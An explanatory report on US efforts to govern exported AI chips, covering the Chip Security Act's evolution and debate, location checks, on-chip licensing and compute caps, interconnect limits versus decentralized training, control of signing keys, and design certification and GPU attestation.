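| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the exporter must provide | Location verification | Any approved way of detecting illegal diversion, including audits and attestations |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
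| Further methods to study | Include checking a chip's workload and altering how smuggled chips function | Tamper prevention, and any other method Commerce chooses |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The March 2026 version, as Rehman quotes it, required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version requires them only so far as they are consistent with Commerce's recommendations to Congress. Cautious recommendations in a July 2027 report could therefore narrow the requirement before it takes effect.

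The bill has had little open opposition in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July its supporters were trying to add it to the defence bill along with two other measures on chips and China, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

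Part of this late momentum came from a scandal. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that lawmakers took a closer look at China's access to chips after learning that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

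A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. It includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as part of the bill. The Act was not yet law as of 9 December, because both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

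### The argument for the Act

Supporters' case comes down to four claims:

1. Smugglers divert enough chips to matter.
2. Exporters can check where chips are at low cost.
3. The checks would deter smugglers or give investigators leads.
4. With checks in place, the US could safely sell more chips to trusted buyers.

FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, argues that smuggled chips power AI models developed by Chinese companies. The prosecutions make it hard to dismiss smuggling as a minor problem. A better objection to location checks is that Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which no location check will reveal. The defence bill treats this as a separate problem. It would make Commerce require licences for remote access too, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

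The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's costs under the bill at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra staff at BIS. Supporters can also point out that the office expected industry's costs to stay below $214 million a year, its threshold for a large burden on the private sector. But that covers only the cost of answering Commerce's requests for information, because the office doesn't count a condition for getting an export licence as a burden of this kind. It didn't estimate the largest expense, which is what companies would spend on building and running the mechanisms.

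Ten people is also a small staff. If checks on a million chips produced 10,000 false alarms, each person would have 1,000 to explain, on top of writing the regulations and processing licences.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, questioned whether the checks would work, calling the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, an Illinois Democrat, cosponsored the bill and has designed chips himself. Nvidia never put the representatives' statement in writing and did not respond when the magazine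 asked about it.

Foster's account comes from one side of a private conversation, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it. Huang told the Senate that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. "Untested" was a doubtful description even in March, because Nvidia had announced the tool three months earlier. The association does have a point if it means the whole industry, because it also represents companies with fewer engineers and less secure chips than Nvidia, which would face the same deadline. A tool that works for cooperative customers also may not work against people trying to fool it.

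The disagreement about deterrence is partly about which mechanism Commerce would choose. Pings would cast suspicion on a sham buyer within weeks, because the chips would stop responding or respond too slowly. Attestations and announced audits would be much less effective. In one case the Washington Examiner describes, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. Someone prepared to do that would also sign a false statement, although Commerce is supposed to accept attestations only from companies it has reason to trust. The exemption for chips inside the United States leaves another gap, since a smuggler could buy chips there that had never had a location check and export them without a licence.

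The Congressional Budget Office expected the Act to expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties. This estimate doesn't support the idea that the checks would lead to many new cases. The checks could still deter smuggling, because a law that deters smugglers also produces few convictions.

The claim about trusted buyers is the weakest of the four. The July 2025 draft expressed the hope that location checks would bring international partners "streamlined and larger shipments", and it suggested faster licensing for chips with the stronger mechanisms. The June 2026 text requires Commerce to report any recommendations for loosening the controls, but does not require it to make or follow any. The budget office expected BIS to refuse more licences under the Act. The rest of the defence bill's chip package also tightens the rules and, according to McGuire, would ban exports of Nvidia's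 Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would therefore accept the checks now for a benefit that a future administration might not deliver.

### What opponents fear

The Act's one-year timetable gives opponents their best technical argument. A year is less than even CNAS's shortest estimate for making governance hardware properly secure, and the June text doesn't direct Commerce to require any physical change to a chip for location checks. In that time, exporters could deliver only software or firmware, written quickly and installed in some of the most valuable data centres in the world. A mistake in that code would affect every chip that ran it. The June text calls for a study of whether new mechanisms could create vulnerabilities, but only as part of the later assessments of stronger methods, after the first mechanisms are in use.

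The record of chips would itself be a security risk. A government database with the location and current user of every exported AI chip would disclose much more than a ping does, and a foreign intelligence service that copied it would know where America's allies have their AI data centres. Commerce could reduce the risk by storing less detail, or by leaving the addresses with the companies and asking for them only when a check fails.

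Foreign buyers might also not want American chips that report to an American company or agency. Some countries have laws on where data may be kept, and the June text requires Commerce to be flexible about them. It also allows a waiver if the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness. The conditions are strict. Commerce would have to find that foreign chips outside the rules are available in sufficient volume, that its other powers haven't solved the problem, and that the mechanisms conflict with US national security interests. By the time it could prove all this, many buyers might already have signed contracts with Huawei or another supplier.

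Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants a defence bill that doesn't harm the AI chip industry. Huang's opening principle before the Senate was that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. According to Techkoll, he also argued for selling China older generations of chips to keep it dependent on American suppliers. If buyers stay dependent because they trust those suppliers, a tracking requirement risks losing the trust of customers who have done nothing wrong, while a smuggler can avoid tracking by taking a chip offline.

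No one knows how many sales this would lose. Nvidia's decision in November to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, before any law made it do so, is some evidence that the loss would be tolerable. However, Nvidia was under heavy political pressure, and neoclouds that need the newest GPUs have few other suppliers. Governments building their own data centres may be harder to persuade.

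### Is a location check a backdoor?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors, and its chief security officer soon argued publicly that they should have no kill switches either, because a hostile party might find and use them. When the regulator summoned Nvidia, the Chip Security Act had been introduced only two months earlier and had not had a committee vote, so some of the loss of trust came from the debate itself.

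A backdoor is a concealed way past a system's normal access controls that lets someone who knows about it read data or issue commands without the owner's permission. A ping check of the usual design allows neither, and the owner knows about it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says the software would not let anyone see which models a chip trains or what data it processes. It adds that operators already collect more revealing information, such as each GPU's power use and temperature. Fleet Intelligence began as optional software that customers install themselves, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

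By this definition, an openly documented location check is not a backdoor. But a buyer in Riyadh or Shenzhen can't easily confirm that the check does only what its documentation describes. Unless Nvidia publishes the code and gives buyers a way to confirm that their chips run it, buyers have to take the company's word. Whoever signs the firmware can also change how the chip behaves in a later update. This is already true of GPUs with signed firmware, even without a location check, so a buyer who thinks Nvidia would plant something harmful already has reason to worry. The Act would add a legal way for the US government to influence the firmware. Independent inspection of the code would address much of this concern for allied buyers, but the Chinese government would probably not accept it.

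A remote off-switch differs from a location check because it lets someone outside the data centre stop the owner's work. A false alarm in a location check leads to a phone call and perhaps an inspection, but with an automatic off-switch it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. A smuggler with a chip's stolen location key can lie about where that chip is, whereas an attacker with the key to an off-switch might be able to halt thousands of chips at once. Even if nobody steals the key, a foreign government would have to consider that Washington could threaten to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

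Under both the July 2025 and June 2026 texts, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip work only inside a permitted area.) The clause doesn't ban Commerce from requiring such mechanisms, and the June text also leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export law untouched.

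Opponents who see location checks as a first step can point to Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. In 2025, before the bill was introduced, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from booting if they weren't properly licensed. The bill as introduced only called for a study of ways to alter smuggled chips, and later drafts dropped the study. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he still plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to prove that it had one before it could connect.

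## Capping how much computing chips can do

Foster wants every advanced GPU to require a licence, which is a form of compute cap. People often use the term to mean either a limit on the work a single chip may do or a limit on how many chips may work together.

The first kind of cap would limit a smuggled GPU in Shenzhen whatever its owner used it for. The second kind would let the same GPU run at full speed for years on tasks such as answering users' questions, but would make it hard to combine with thousands of others in a training run.

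### Metering and licences

A chip that caps its own computing needs an allowance of operations it may still perform and a meter that counts operations and subtracts them from the allowance. Before the allowance runs out, the owner asks a licensing authority for more. The authority replies with a licence, which is a short message signed with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key before adding to its allowance. If no valid licence arrives in time, the chip slows down or stops.

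This is offline licensing. The request and the licence can travel on a memory stick, so the chip itself never has to go online.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, and has an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP. At full load the allowance lasts:

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

In 100 days the chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days and would use up 100,000 allowances. If an authority granted each chip only one allowance per 100 days, the developer would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time.

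The authority would notice a request for 100,000 allowances, but it couldn't tell from the number what the allowances were for, because a company running a popular chatbot on 29,000 busy chips would ask for just as many. To treat the two requests differently, the authority needs evidence of what the chips are doing, which a meter doesn't supply.

Somebody also has to decide what the meter counts. A meter that counted only FLOP would miss any training done in whole-number arithmetic.

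*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using caps like these to enforce a worldwide pause on training above some threshold. They expect any fixed threshold to become outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. They suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold when a model matches earlier results on broad tests with less computing. Licences would suit this plan, since the authority could sign smaller allowances without touching the chips.

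### Petrie's embedded off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design for a cap of this kind. The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block has its own allowance and does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

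The blocks are off unless somebody keeps renewing them. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal might never reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building without internet access.

Most details of the design block a particular way of cheating. To stop owners from reusing a licence, each security block generates a new random number, called a nonce, for every request and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The nonce is 128 bits long. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed their licences twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion nonces, and the chance that a new one matched any of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

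An owner might also try to replace the authority's public key with their own and then sign licences themselves. To prevent this, the manufacturer builds the key permanently into the circuit. A public key isn't secret, so reading it off the chip doesn't help an attacker.

The remaining option is to attack the chip physically. A focused ion beam can cut and rewire circuits, and a well-timed voltage change or laser pulse can make a chip skip a check. If the chip had only one block, the attacker would have to succeed just once, but with 10,000 they have to disable most or all of them without damaging the logic next to them. If each attempt had a 99.9% chance of working and the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000.

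Redundancy doesn't help against a flaw that all the blocks share. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key or broke the signature method could license every chip that used it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and mixing several kinds of block, including some that resist attacks by quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. Auditors would also have to check that every useful path through the chip passes through a block, because an owner could write software that used only an unblocked path.

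The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The engineering effort is harder to estimate. Petrie concedes that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and that a fault in them could stop legitimate work.

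Owners of isolated data centres may dislike having to send the nonces out, because random numbers look just like encrypted data and a guard can't easily tell whether a file contains nonces or stolen secrets. The amount of data is small. Petrie puts it at about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 blocks at 16 bytes per nonce would produce 160 kilobytes.

Power cuts would also be a nuisance, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip is switched off. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, so that a network failure wouldn't stop the chips. But if a data centre lost both power and its network connection, all its chips would be unusable until new licences arrived.

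Smuggling is a more serious problem. Because the main design stores no secret on the chip, a nonce doesn't prove which chip produced it. A smuggler in Shenzhen could pass nonces to a front company in Malaysia, which would submit them as if its own registered chips had produced them. The authority would still limit the total, since licences for 1,000 chips can't run 1,100. But to keep those 1,000 chips out of China, it would have to combine licensing with the location checks or inspections described earlier.

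The main attacker Petrie imagines is a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A hostile state would be more dangerous because it might have helped make the chips or might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

Nobody has reported building a chip with these blocks, although the signature circuits and random number generators are established technology. Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms in general have no functional prototypes, and says embedded off-switches still need research and development.

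### Slowing down instead of stopping

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND described a gentler version of offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). According to Ansari, a GPU in their scheme drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

That cap would be almost as effective as stopping the 10²⁶ FLOP training run, because the 29,000 chips would need 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, to finish it. A smuggler would need a hundred unlicensed GPUs to replace one licensed GPU, which would cost $3.5 million at $35,000 each. An honest owner whose renewal was late would be much better off than under Petrie's design, because the chip could still save its work and report what was wrong. But it couldn't keep a hospital's AI service running at normal speed.

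The RAND paper also points to counters built into chips on sale today. The H100, for example, tracks its FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. A manufacturer could add logic, which today's chips lack, to compare these counts with limits set by a licence. This would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined cheat, because the counters were designed for finding faults and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari would use them where cloud companies cooperate, and save better-protected designs, such as a guarded processor in a sealed enclosure, for treaties.

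Companies already limit their products in similar ways for commercial reasons. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which makes processor features available by licence. Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among virtual desktops gives a desktop full capacity for 20 minutes while it looks for a licence, then reduces performance if it doesn't find one. These products show that customers will accept licensed hardware, at least when they know about the licensing before they buy. They are weaker evidence that the limits are secure, because customers who want support and updates have good reason not to bypass them. CNAS warns that commercial versions usually aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

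For existing chips, CNAS suggests starting with firmware-based licensing on exports to places where the risk of diversion is high. The chip must accept only firmware signed by its maker and block a return to older versions, or the owner could remove the licensing code. Petrie had proposed a firmware off-switch before the embedded one, as the fastest option, but acknowledges that a sophisticated physical attack might need to defeat only a single point. A chip that is already offline in Shenzhen also won't receive the update unless its owner installs it.

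CNAS proposes adding a hardened security module to later generations of chips, which would let a chip run only with current firmware and, where required, a current licence. Owners would then have to install each security fix to keep using the chip. CNAS suggests first making tampering leave visible marks, which is enough if inspectors visit occasionally, and only later trying to prevent it altogether.

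The closest thing to a working demonstration restricted unauthorised use of an AI model rather than limiting the use of a chip. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security did this in November 2023 with the security module of an Intel processor, according to a Wired story excerpted by CNAS (2024).

### Keeping chips in small groups

A cap on communication between groups of chips relies on ordinary training needing far more of it than inference does. During training, each group holds a copy of the model and has to exchange its changes to the weights with every other group before the next step, whereas during inference one group can answer a user's question on its own.

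Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference in data traffic between training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, and using it to answer questions. In training, one full set of changes to the weights is about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a group of GPUs might have to send and receive that much roughly every 10 seconds. A group of 72 GPUs answering questions would produce up to 720,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is only about 1.4 megabytes.

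Kulp and colleagues proposed using this difference to create a "fixed set". Chips within an authorised group, or pod, could communicate at full speed, but their links to chips outside it would be slow. Ansari traces a specific limit for these outside links, below 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s), to a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

If the whole pod could send only 1 GB/s, DeepSeek-R1's 1.3 terabytes would take about 22 minutes to send, after a step that takes 10 seconds to compute. Training would be more than a hundred times slower. If the limit applied to each of the pod's 72 chips instead, the pod could send the data in under 20 seconds, and training would take only about three times as long as with no limit.

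No chip on the market has a fixed set built in, and Ansari rates the chip-level version as speculative. Limits in the surrounding network are much closer to use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a working version on two rented servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time but would not affect inference, except when the servers first loaded a model. They also mention a prototype from another team, Amodo, that limits bandwidth for each tray of chips.

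A bandwidth limit that suits two GPUs may be too low for a pod of 72. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate that 72 GPUs could need 1.4 MB/s for inference alone, so the limit would have to rise with the size of the pod.

Their prototype would also be easy to cheat because it runs as software on the owner's machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". An inspector would want separate equipment to enforce the limit, and would have to make sure that no extra cable bypassed it. They also didn't test scientific work such as weather simulation, which can run on AI chips and might need fast links among many of them.

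Pods would have to be small as well as isolated. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes giving each pod only the machines, memory and outside bandwidth it needs to serve models up to a fixed size. A pod could still train a model by itself. At the speed in the earlier example, 72 chips would do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, which is a fortieth of the EU's threshold but enough to train a useful model.

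### Training over slow links

The main technical objection to fixed sets is that training may not need fast links for much longer. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without exchanging data with the others. It then sends only the total change in its weights, and all the groups apply the average and continue training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that groups can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

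Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their four GPUs. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, in bursts that their monitor recorded at 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s. A limit of 1 MB/s easily caught these bursts, but the proposed limit of 1 GB/s would have let them through.

A larger run supports the same conclusion. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The GPUs computed for 20 minutes, exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, and repeated this until the model had learned from 1.1 trillion tokens. They were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data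 centre on nearly twice as much text.

Compression made this possible. Out of every 4,096 changes to the weights, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value of each and 12 bits for its position. It kept the remainder and added it to the next round, so the smaller changes weren't lost. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this reduces the data by:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times

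An update for the whole model therefore shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant could download at 500 megabits per second and upload at 110 (about 0.06 and 0.014 GB/s). Those speeds look too low for the timings they report, because downloading 19 updates of 2 gigabytes in 70 seconds would take over 0.5 GB/s. Even that rate is within the 1 GB/s limit.

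One of the leading developers, Google DeepMind (2026), trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, or about 0.25 to 0.63 GB/s. In its tests, models trained this way matched conventionally trained ones. A limit of 1 GB/s for each pod would not have prevented any of these runs.

What would a stricter limit do? These are the sending times for one exchange:

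| What a group sends | At 1 GB/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to a 671-billion-weight model, at 16 bits each | 22 minutes | 15.5 days |
| All changes to an 8-billion-weight model, at 16 bits each | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| A compressed Covenant-72B update | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |

Each participant in the Covenant-72B run had to download every other participant's update, so receiving took longer than sending. At 1 MB/s, downloading 19 updates would take more than 10 hours, and the run would have been over 30 times slower. If the participants had trained for 500 steps between exchanges instead of 30, the run would have been about three times slower, provided the model still learned well from such rare and heavily compressed updates. Nobody seems to have tested that combination at this scale. Still, a limit a thousand times stricter than the original proposal might not be enough.

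These runs remain far smaller than the leading ones. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a twentieth of the EU's threshold and about a two-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In 2026 Macrocosmos, a company that develops distributed training, reported a test with 100 billion weights. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that the test ran for about two days on 48 GPUs and covered only 1.1 billion tokens, so it used roughly 700 times less computation than Covenant-72B. But the Macrocosmos method divides the model among the participants, so a cheat could use it to train a model too large for any one pod.

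Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the computation used in training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for leading models. It still thought internet runs were unlikely to catch up this decade, because it doubted that volunteers and small companies would gather enough chips, not because of a shortage of bandwidth. It considered internet training at the leading scale technically feasible.

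This does little to help a fixed-set rule, because the rule is meant to restrain large companies and governments that already own the chips. A developer with the 29,000 chips from the earlier example could divide them into about 400 pods of 72. DiLoCo gets less efficient as groups are added. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing. If that pattern continued, 400 pods would need about three times as much computing as one large cluster, so the 100-day run would take most of a year. A government in a hurry might still accept that delay.

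The penalty may also shrink. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each group exchanges fewer numbers with more partners, and reports that this limits the loss of quality as the number of groups grows. Companies have their own reasons to fund such research, since one failed chip can hold up all the others in conventional training. *Agora* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Groups that work more independently can carry on while one of them is repaired.

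Reinforcement learning also weakens the fixed set. A developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference and need little communication. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run, the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing as those adjusting the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their limits may not stop this kind of training.

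Ansari found no published analysis of what bandwidth limit would block leading training runs while permitting legitimate work. Until one exists, a fixed set is better understood as making forbidden training slower and more expensive than as preventing it. Allowances don't have this weakness, because a chip uses up its allowance just as fast on a slow network as on a fast one. However, they give whoever signs the licences a great deal of power.

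### Who would hold the keys

CNAS suggests that either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew licences. A manufacturer already knows its chips and customers, but it might be tempted to charge for renewals on hardware it has already sold. A national regulator would answer to voters at home, but not to the foreign companies and governments whose chips it could stop.

The case for giving somebody this power is that circumstances may change faster than hardware can. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of training AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. A government could ban the method immediately but would have no quick way to stop people who ignored the ban. If their chips needed licences, the government could refuse to renew those licences.

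Ansari states the objection that the power to disable chips remotely would be a "single point of geopolitical leverage", which many states would refuse to accept. If Brazil owned 100,000 chips that needed a monthly licence from Washington, its ministers would know during any tariff dispute that their AI services could stop within a month.

One answer is to divide the signing power. Ansari describes proposals in which a licence needs the approval of all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can stop every chip. If any three are enough, no government can stop the chips alone, but three allies can stop them or keep licensing them over the objections of the other two.

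The usual design also makes disagreement between the governments dangerous. Chips stop when their licences run out, so a long enough argument would stop them even though nobody had decided to. The governments could instead let chips run until a majority voted to disable them. Owners would be safer from deadlock, but a smuggler could keep a chip offline so that it never received the order. Longer licences are a compromise. A one-year licence would give Brazil time to negotiate or find other suppliers, but it would also let a thief use a stolen chip for up to a year.

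No prototype of shared control over training exists, and Ansari rates the idea speculative. The cryptography for requiring several signatures is well established. The open questions are mostly about institutions, such as which governments get a key and what happens when one doesn't respond. Petrie adds that the group would need backup copies of its keys in several places, because the chips would be permanently disabled if every copy were destroyed.

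The governments could also agree on rules in advance. In its part on international agreements, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements based on rulesets from discretionary enforcement. Under a ruleset, a chip might run any job below an agreed size without outside approval, so Washington couldn't block those jobs to punish Brazil over tariffs. But the governments would still need a way to change the rules as AI advances, and whoever controlled the changes would have much of the power that the ruleset was meant to remove.

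Another reply is that many users already depend on a foreign company that can cut them off. A Brazilian firm that rents chips from an American cloud provider can lose access the same day, and cloud companies routinely suspend customers who break their terms. This is a fair point about companies that rent, but it is unlikely to persuade governments that buy their own chips because they want to avoid that dependence.

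The strongest reply is that a buyer facing an outright ban might reasonably prefer a chip that needs a licence over no chip. Kulp and colleagues were looking for ways to exempt chips from export controls, and CNAS proposes that the US promise chip designers access to certain foreign markets if they build in specific security features. A buyer in Brazil, who can still hope for an ordinary export licence, would gain much less from such a deal.

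Chip designers would also have to agree, since only Nvidia can add security blocks to its GPUs, and it has already publicly opposed kill switches. Congress could overrule Nvidia, but it couldn't make foreign customers buy chips with these controls. If Huawei offered Brazil a somewhat slower chip that ran without anyone's permission, Brazil's government would have to weigh the lost speed against the independence it gained.

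## Certifying what a chip has done

Certification could provide evidence about what a chip is doing that a meter can't, but the word covers two different activities. A government can certify a chip design by examining it and judging it secure enough to sell on easier terms. A chip in use can also produce signed records of its own work, which an outsider can check. The government approves a design once, before anyone sells the chip, whereas the chip has to keep producing records for as long as it runs. The two activities merge only in a chip with one model built into its circuits, because the design determines what the chip will run.

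### Approving a design

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), Burga proposed that BIS award a "High Security" certificate to chips that are hard to smuggle or misuse. At the time, a new US rule let each company in the partly restricted countries receive up to the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without an export licence. Burga wanted to cut this limit to 200 in less trusted places, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, but leave it at 1,700 for certified chips. A designer of certified chips could then sell each customer there 8.5 times as many without a licence as a designer of uncertified chips could.

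To earn the certificate, a designer would have to show either that BIS can regularly confirm that the chips haven't gone to a forbidden destination, or that the chips become much less useful for training if they do. In both cases tampering must be expensive or leave marks, and Burga suggests that the cost should rise with every chip altered. A software workaround that costs a smuggler $1 million to develop and unlocks 10,000 chips costs only $100 per chip, but if each chip needs $20,000 of laboratory work, altering all 10,000 costs $200 million.

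BIS would approve each chip model once, instead of reviewing every shipment. Exporters would have to report any sign of successful tampering, and BIS could revoke the certificate. Revocation would stop further sales on the easier terms but wouldn't recover chips already sold.

Burga puts the burden of proof on the designers, because BIS has too few staff to do all the testing, and suggests that the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology help to judge the results. The precedent is a 2016 rule that exempts sensitive data from normal export restrictions if its owner encrypts it to a set standard. American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard. Encryption standards can be precise, but Burga concedes that BIS may struggle to specify chip security precisely in advance. Officials would then have to use their discretion in judging evidence that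 the applicant had chosen.

The draft rule would accept location checks 60 days after publication and performance limits after ten months. CNAS's shortest estimate for making governance hardware secure was 18 months, so the early certificates would probably be based on location checks alone.

The lower limit would also be easier to evade than it looks. Burga notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. Collecting 10,000 chips would take six companies at the old limit and 50 at the new one. At $3,000 each, 50 companies would cost $150,000, a tiny fraction of the chips' $250 million value. Finding sellers willing to supply 50 unknown firms would be harder than setting up the companies.

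In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule that Burga wanted to amend, so the numbers no longer apply. The principle could still apply to the licences that Malaysian buyers have needed since November 2026, if BIS approved certified chips more readily. But one of Burga's reassurances, that a worthless certificate would leave the controls no weaker than before, would no longer hold. It relied on certified chips only keeping the existing limit. If a certificate led BIS to approve sales it would otherwise refuse, a worthless one would allow the export of chips that the controls would have blocked.

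### From a fused-in key to a signed report

Even a chip with an approved design can train a forbidden model, so a regulator may also want evidence about the work. Existing AI chips offer a starting point, which their makers developed for a commercial reason. Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model on GPUs in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia, without letting the data centre's staff copy it. On Nvidia's chips, as Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and Nvidia's earlier account of the H100 describe, the process runs as follows:

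1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the GPU. Software and firmware never have access to it. This key is the root of trust, on which every later step depends.
2. When the GPU starts, it verifies its firmware and records measurements of what it has loaded. A measurement is a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original.
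3. The GPU opens a secure connection to a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor. This is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the data centre's administrators can't read it or change it unnoticed.
4. The GPU and the main processor sign their measurements. These signed statements are the attestation.
5. A verifier outside the data centre compares the measurements with a list of approved values. If they match, the developer releases the key that decrypts the model.

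Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. It establishes which software started on which chip, but what the chip does afterwards depends on that software. If the customer loads a general-purpose system that runs any code typed into it, the attestation will be accurate but reveal almost nothing about the work. To prove that the chips only answered questions, the customer would have to load a program that can do nothing else, and somebody would have to read its code before adding its hash to the approved list.

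Such a program could also keep records for a regulator. For example, Ansari says a developer might prove, without revealing the model, that a particular safety test ran and gave a particular result, that a forbidden dataset was not used in training, or that training took less computation than a legal threshold. These functions don't come with the chip, and Nvidia warns customers on its product page that its protected mode "does not certify a workload by itself".

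Protected mode also makes existing oversight through cloud companies harder. A company that can't read its customers' data can tell a regulator little about their work, except what it can infer from outside signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from such signs and from activity inside the servers. No one has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work.

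Nvidia runs its own attestation service, which suits a developer who already trusts Nvidia. A regulator could run a separate verifier, but would still depend on Nvidia to identify which keys belong to genuine chips and which firmware is good. The Chinese government, for example, would have to consider that the US government might press Nvidia to vouch for a chip that isn't genuine.

### What current chips can attest

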